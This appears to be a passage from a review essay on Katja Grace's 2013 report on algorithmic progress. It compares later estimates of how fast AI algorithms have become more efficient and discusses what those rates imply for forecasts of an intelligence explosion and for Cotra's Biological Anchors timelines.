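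Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, described a common pattern in language processing. An almost trivial rule often does fairly well. For example, a program that links every pronoun to the most recent possible noun is right 75 to 80 percent of the time. Moderately hard work then brings a clear improvement, but after that even huge amounts of data and effort add little. Davis recalled a 1979 program, written by one graduate student, that correctly extracted about 40 percent of the facts from certain news stories. He thought the best systems some 35 years later scored about 65 percent, though on different tests.

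The report also includes the result that soon made this picture out of date. In October 2012, a team led by Geoffrey Hinton entered ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify the objects in photographs. The team's error rate was 15 percent, compared with around 25 percent for everyone else. In an email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun wrote that the team had used a well-established kind of neural network, which he had helped pioneer. He attributed the win to very efficient code for graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of experimenting. As with Rybka in 2008, software and hardware improved together, so we can't tell from the error rate alone how much each contributed.

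The 2013 picture of machine learning no longer holds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They gave each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score, set so that a model scores 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. On this scale, the best models improved steadily with no sign of a plateau, and from about April 2024 they improved almost twice as fast as before. The method often detects an acceleration in simulated data that contains none, so the speedup is less certain than the steady rise.

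### Less computation for the same performance

The 2013 report does not measure how much computation a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, the network with which Hinton's team had won, in results OpenAI published in 2020. Newer networks could match AlexNet with about 4 times less training computation by 2014, 11 times less by April 2017 and 44 times less by May 2019. The computation needed halved about every 15 months, a pace 17 to 56 percent faster than that of hardware. In machine translation, a new design needed 61 times less computation to match a program from three years earlier.

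These figures leave out AlexNet's own contribution. OpenAI pointed out that the first program to do something new may make an impossible computation possible, even if it still takes a lot of computing power, and a measure that starts from that program misses this gain. OpenAI also warned that it had data on only a few tasks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues extended the idea to general capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as

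C = k ln F + b,

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared large and small models within three families from Meta, since the models in each family share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

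The uncertainty is large because k is in the denominator and varied between the families. One family implied a yearly factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. When the researchers looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got a central estimate of about 9. They assumed, but could not test, that methods save the same proportion of computation at every scale.

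MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and puts the yearly factor of improvement between 16 and 60, against about 3 in the 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends heavily on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for weaker methods, so later models could match them with much less. The estimate may be right about how fast others catch up with such models, but it probably overstates how fast the best methods improve.

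The estimates also include savings from better data, which Grace would hardly have called an algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts these savings along with those from better algorithms, and therefore calls the usual name "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two by training small language models with every combination of public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7.

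The table converts the estimates into halving times. Hardware that doubles every 18 to 24 months improves by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 a year.

| Measurement | Period | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AlexNet-level accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 15 months |
| OpenAI, translation | Three years to 2017 | 3.9 | 6 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, many tests | Up to 2025 | 6 (range 1–50) | 5 months |
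| MIRI, catching up | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–3 months |
| Patel and Han, data and models | 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Patel and Han, models only | 2019–2025 | 1.2 | 38 months |

All the central estimates exceed the pace of hardware progress except the last, which is 47 to 63 percent of that pace. In Patel and Han's experiment, the part of the progress closest to Grace's definition therefore falls roughly at the bottom of her range. This comparison is limited because Patel and Han trained only small models, for which careful selection of data probably matters more. They also argue that the main value of new model designs was to make much larger training runs possible, and a small-scale test cannot measure that.

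### The acceleration of 2026

The newest data come from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any further training, predicts text it has not seen. The text here was OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

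Like Grace's accuracy figures, the curve does not hold computation fixed, so better methods, better data and larger training runs could each have changed its slope. The LessWrong critic gw (2026) thinks, in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the steep section reflects a backlog of research, and its slope is weak evidence of the long-term rate of progress.

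Loss also leaves out some of the progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

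Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, rather than computation, has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. If outsiders have also overestimated the training computation of other recent models, then estimates of algorithmic progress that rely on public figures for it, such as the sixfold estimate, are too low.

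## What does the report imply about an intelligence explosion, and how was it used?

Grace treated the speed of past progress as a clue to how long an intelligence explosion would take. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, she wrote, an explosion might take that long too. Large jumps would make the transition more abrupt. They would also help a small project get and stay ahead, especially if new insights improve performance immediately rather than over many years. A local takeoff, in which one project gets ahead of everyone else, is less likely if ideas pass easily between groups.

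Grace did not apply these rules to her results, and concluded only that they have "interesting implications for AI trajectories". If we apply her first rule to the solvers, an explosion would take between one year (the doubling time of CPLEX) and about five years (the halving time of the slowest SAT series). The biggest jumps in the solver and chess data equaled roughly four years of normal progress, which is a useful lead but one that competitors could close. She had little evidence about sharing beyond the chess programmers who borrowed from open-source engines.

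The first rule is the weakest. A doubling time measures how long one doubling takes, but an explosion could involve one doubling or thirty. Doubling times also reflect the pace of human researchers, and Grace thought AI researchers would probably be more productive.

### What Yudkowsky wanted to measure

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares an intelligence explosion to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron could split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. If k is below one, the reaction levels off. In Chicago k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. For AI, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

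Yudkowsky described three cases. With k below one, an AI's self-improvement fizzles out. For example, if w units of mental work improve an AI by only log(w), feeding the gain back in gives log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more, and the sequence soon stops growing. With k slightly above one, economic growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the world's mental work. With k far above one, an AI improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses everyone else. Yudkowsky expected the last case, partly because evolution did not need exponentially more time to get from earlier hominids to modern humans.

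Progress in chess seems to point against an intelligence explosion if we measure it in Elo points, because each gain of a fixed size requires multiplying the computer's speed. But the computation needed to reach a fixed strength has fallen exponentially. The historical record can therefore support either side of the debate until someone specifies which quantity feeds back into research.

Yudkowsky wanted people to settle arguments about an intelligence explosion by expressing their positions as curves relating cumulative investment to output, and by stating which historical observations would refute them. He also wanted to know whether growth early in an explosion would be smooth or "jerky". Grace's report provided evidence on smoothness and output, but almost none on investment.

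### Why the missing inputs matter

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation that makes the gap easy to see. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms and L the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is

g_A = L^λ · A^(−β),

where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. For A to grow at a steady rate, effort must grow just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, so λ·g_L = β·g_A. The return to research is therefore

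r = λ/β = g_A / g_L.

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the research effort available on the same computers, then progress speeds up when r is above one and slows down when r is below one.

Grace measured g_A but not g_L. Her industrial and handcrafted SAT problems give a g_A of about 0.21 a year. If effort on SAT solvers grew by 10 percent a year, r would be about 2, which would be enough for an explosion under these assumptions. If effort grew by 40 percent a year, r would be about 0.5 and progress would slow down. Both rates of effort growth are invented, and the report has no data for choosing between them.

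Later researchers have tried to fill this gap. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of software and AI, by Erdil and co-authors and by Eth and Davidson. Both estimate that constant research effort would not produce accelerating progress by itself, so any acceleration would have to come from AI adding to the effort.

### Hanson's puzzle

In 2013, while the report was still a draft, the economist Robin Hanson found it odd that algorithms had apparently improved at a rate within a factor of two of hardware's. Hardware has improved much faster than almost any other useful product, and it is developed very differently from algorithms. Huge companies develop chips through tightly coordinated research, while many small teams write algorithms, mostly for their own special problems, and copy one another.

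Hanson suggested four possible causes:

- Both technologies are digital, which makes formal reasoning about them easier. But many other digital technologies don't grow as fast.
- Both groups use software in their work, so better software might speed up both. But people in the two fields rarely give it much credit.
- Better algorithms might be what makes each new generation of chips possible. This did not match what he had heard.
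- Better hardware might be what makes better algorithms possible.

He preferred the last explanation, that programmers may always have plenty of decent ideas but lack the computing power to explore them. He later added a second version, in which people already know better algorithms that are too demanding for existing machines and only become useful on bigger ones.

Hanson used this explanation to predict that progress would slow for serial algorithms but continue for parallel ones, because processors that run one step at a time had stopped improving quickly while parallel hardware had not. He expected progress in parallel algorithms to slow once parallel hardware did. He concluded that governments should subsidise hardware research over algorithm research. He also concluded that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains, because an AI that rewrites its own code would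 soon run out of improvements that its computer could find or use.

The similarity between the rates of algorithmic and hardware progress is less striking than it looked in 2013. In the individual comparisons, algorithmic progress ranged from 28 to 233 percent of hardware progress, and nearly half of the algorithm families in Thompson and Sherry's survey barely improved. Grace's sample favoured fields with fast progress, which would bring the average closer to the pace of hardware even if the two had no common cause.

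There is also evidence that ideas alone can produce large gains. Modern SAT solvers beat old ones even on a computer from 1999, so a programmer who had today's ideas in 1999 could have used them. Koch's team found that mixed integer programming algorithms kept advancing after hardware gains stalled, contrary to Hanson's prediction. However, the new SAT solvers had a much bigger advantage on the modern computer, so how much some ideas help seems to depend on the hardware.

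### Christiano's chess prize

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wanted to separate these effects. In 2021 he offered between $1,000 and $10,000 for a chess experiment described in his post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The first category, better software, matters most for predicting what would happen if AI massively increased research on software while hardware stayed the same.

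Christiano's design used two matches. In the first, an old engine runs on the computer it was written for, and the test measures how little computation a new engine needs to beat it. This shows improvement at the task the old programmers were working on. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the test measures how much computation the old engine needs to catch up. This result also includes the benefit of adapting to modern hardware. In Christiano's made-up example, the new engine needs only 1 percent of the old computer's computation, a 100-fold gain, while the old engine needs 10,000 times as much computation as the new one.

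Christiano suggested Fritz, the 1995 world computer chess champion, as the old engine. Opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb can make a program stronger even on an old machine. He wanted to exclude them if producing them had taken more computation than programmers had available at the time.

Hippke compared the chess program Fritz with Stockfish 8, from 2016. Christiano read the results as showing that modern software would have cut the computation needed to win in 1995 by a factor of about 50, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of computation by a factor of much more than 1,000. Measured in doublings, software therefore contributed less than 57 percent as much as hardware, which is near or below the bottom of Grace's range. Software looked far more important when the goal was to reach modern strength with the old program, because Fritz could hardly do so on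 any computer.

In a discussion of neural networks, one commenter objected that chess has a long, steady record because it never had a huge breakthrough, and is therefore a poor guide to AI. Christiano replied that returns to research in several fields would still be evidence about another. If doubling research doubled performance in a few domains, he would expect something similar in AI. He also offered $100 to $1,000 for a good estimate of total investment in chess programming, the kind of input data Grace lacked.

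### Gains that depend on scale

For language models, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency do depend on bigger computers. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring how much more computation the models needed. Together, the improvements they tested made models less than 10 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for other improvements still left the total below 100 times.

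The rest appeared only when they considered larger models. They estimated the following gains at the scale of 2023, about 10^22 operations.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total, measured in doublings. For someone training models with only 10^16 operations, algorithms might have improved 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring. This supports Hanson's view that hardware determines how much better algorithms help. The results also count against smooth progress, since one design change accounts for most of the gain.

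The large figures are extrapolations from experiments on Transformers with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A small error in the measured trend becomes a large one when the trend is extended to the scale of 2023. The LSTMs might also have performed better with better tuning.

These results are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion than they may seem. A company that stopped buying chips might still have a lot of computing power. It would keep all the gains its existing computers allow, and its AI could look for more, though finding them would be difficult. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important new method may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Automated researchers would then need many large experiments, and the supply of chips would limit how many they could run.

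### Could AI research accelerate on fixed hardware?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in chips or human researchers. In their model, this happens if the product of three factors is greater than one: the return to research, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. Fully automating research would not be enough by itself, because ideas might become harder to find more quickly than AI became better at finding them.

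The collected estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for all the methods used to build a model. Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold. If overall research effort tripled each year, the estimates of algorithmic improvement imply a return to research between 0.4 and 2.1. The higher values may not apply to a world with fixed hardware, because some of the measured efficiency gains came from larger training runs. No public figures show how much computation the companies use to run AI systems that do research.

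For their main estimate, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived, so by this estimate the feedback is still too weak, though it has been getting stronger. The calculation is rough, and self-reported speedups are a poor substitute for measured research output.

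An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that training a model has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part no longer needed any compute, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such brief accelerations because AI will probably be better at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, than at designing new kinds of models. A few years of rapid algorithmic progress would therefore not prove that an intelligence explosion had begun.

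### Who used the numbers?

Hernandez and Brown quoted Grace's main conclusion in their 2020 paper for OpenAI, and her warning that the estimates were probably optimistic. They used her report to make the more modest point that algorithms and hardware can improve at similar rates, so even a simple model of AI progress should include both. They also extended her analysis of mixed integer programming.

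The report had a more indirect influence on Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, which brings that date closer. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra says she relied mainly on OpenAI's result for image recognition, where the computation needed halved about every 16 months. Grace's results reached her through Christiano, who summarised them as halving times between 13 and 36 months.

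Christiano's range is slightly faster than the report's main finding, which is that algorithms improve 50 to 100 percent as fast as hardware. If hardware doubles every 18 to 24 months, that finding implies halving times between 18 and 48 months. Two of the three SAT series also had halving times longer than 36 months.

Cotra then adjusted the figures by judgment. She thought both sources probably overstated progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can directly optimise for a narrow, well-defined benchmark. Grace had given a similar warning about her own data. Cotra assumed halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on which comparison she used, and capped total future savings at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. *Biological Anchors* forecast a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

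The adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, which Astral Codex Ten compares with a later estimate of 200 percent. She expected the effective computation behind the best models, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The error about algorithms accounts for roughly three quarters of that gap, measured in doublings. Grace's figures would have reduced the error without removing it, because even her fastest domain improved by only about 100 percent a year.

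This is partly because progress is often faster on harder tasks, and matching a 2012 image recognition program had become easy. Grace's SAT data showed some sign of this, since solving times fell faster on the harder problems. Cotra had chosen not to examine the report in detail, partly because it mostly predated modern machine learning.

Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the comparisons with biology and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. His objection would apply to Grace's data too, because a halving time can't describe an invention that makes a previously impossible task possible. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that most of his criticism concerns assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly did not make. So far,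 AI has advanced without the new approach he expected, though his view that AGI would arrive before 2050 now looks better than Cotra's median date.

AI Impacts, the project Grace co-founded, also repeated her findings. Its 2017 page on algorithmic progress gives the estimate of 50 to 100 percent "with low confidence". AI Impacts says there that it had not recently examined the topic carefully and that machine learning had sped up since 2013. The page is therefore not a second measurement. The project extended Grace's question about smoothness to many other technologies, using the same method as in its chess study.

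Other work resembles the report, but it isn't clear that the report influenced it. Christiano's chess experiment is close to Grace's suggestion that researchers rerun historical programs on modern computers. He developed the idea in a discussion with Carl Shulman, and Grace thanked both men in 2013 for their help with the report, but he doesn't mention the report in his description of the prize. Gundlach and colleagues begin their review of earlier measurements of efficiency in machine learning with OpenAI's 2020 paper.
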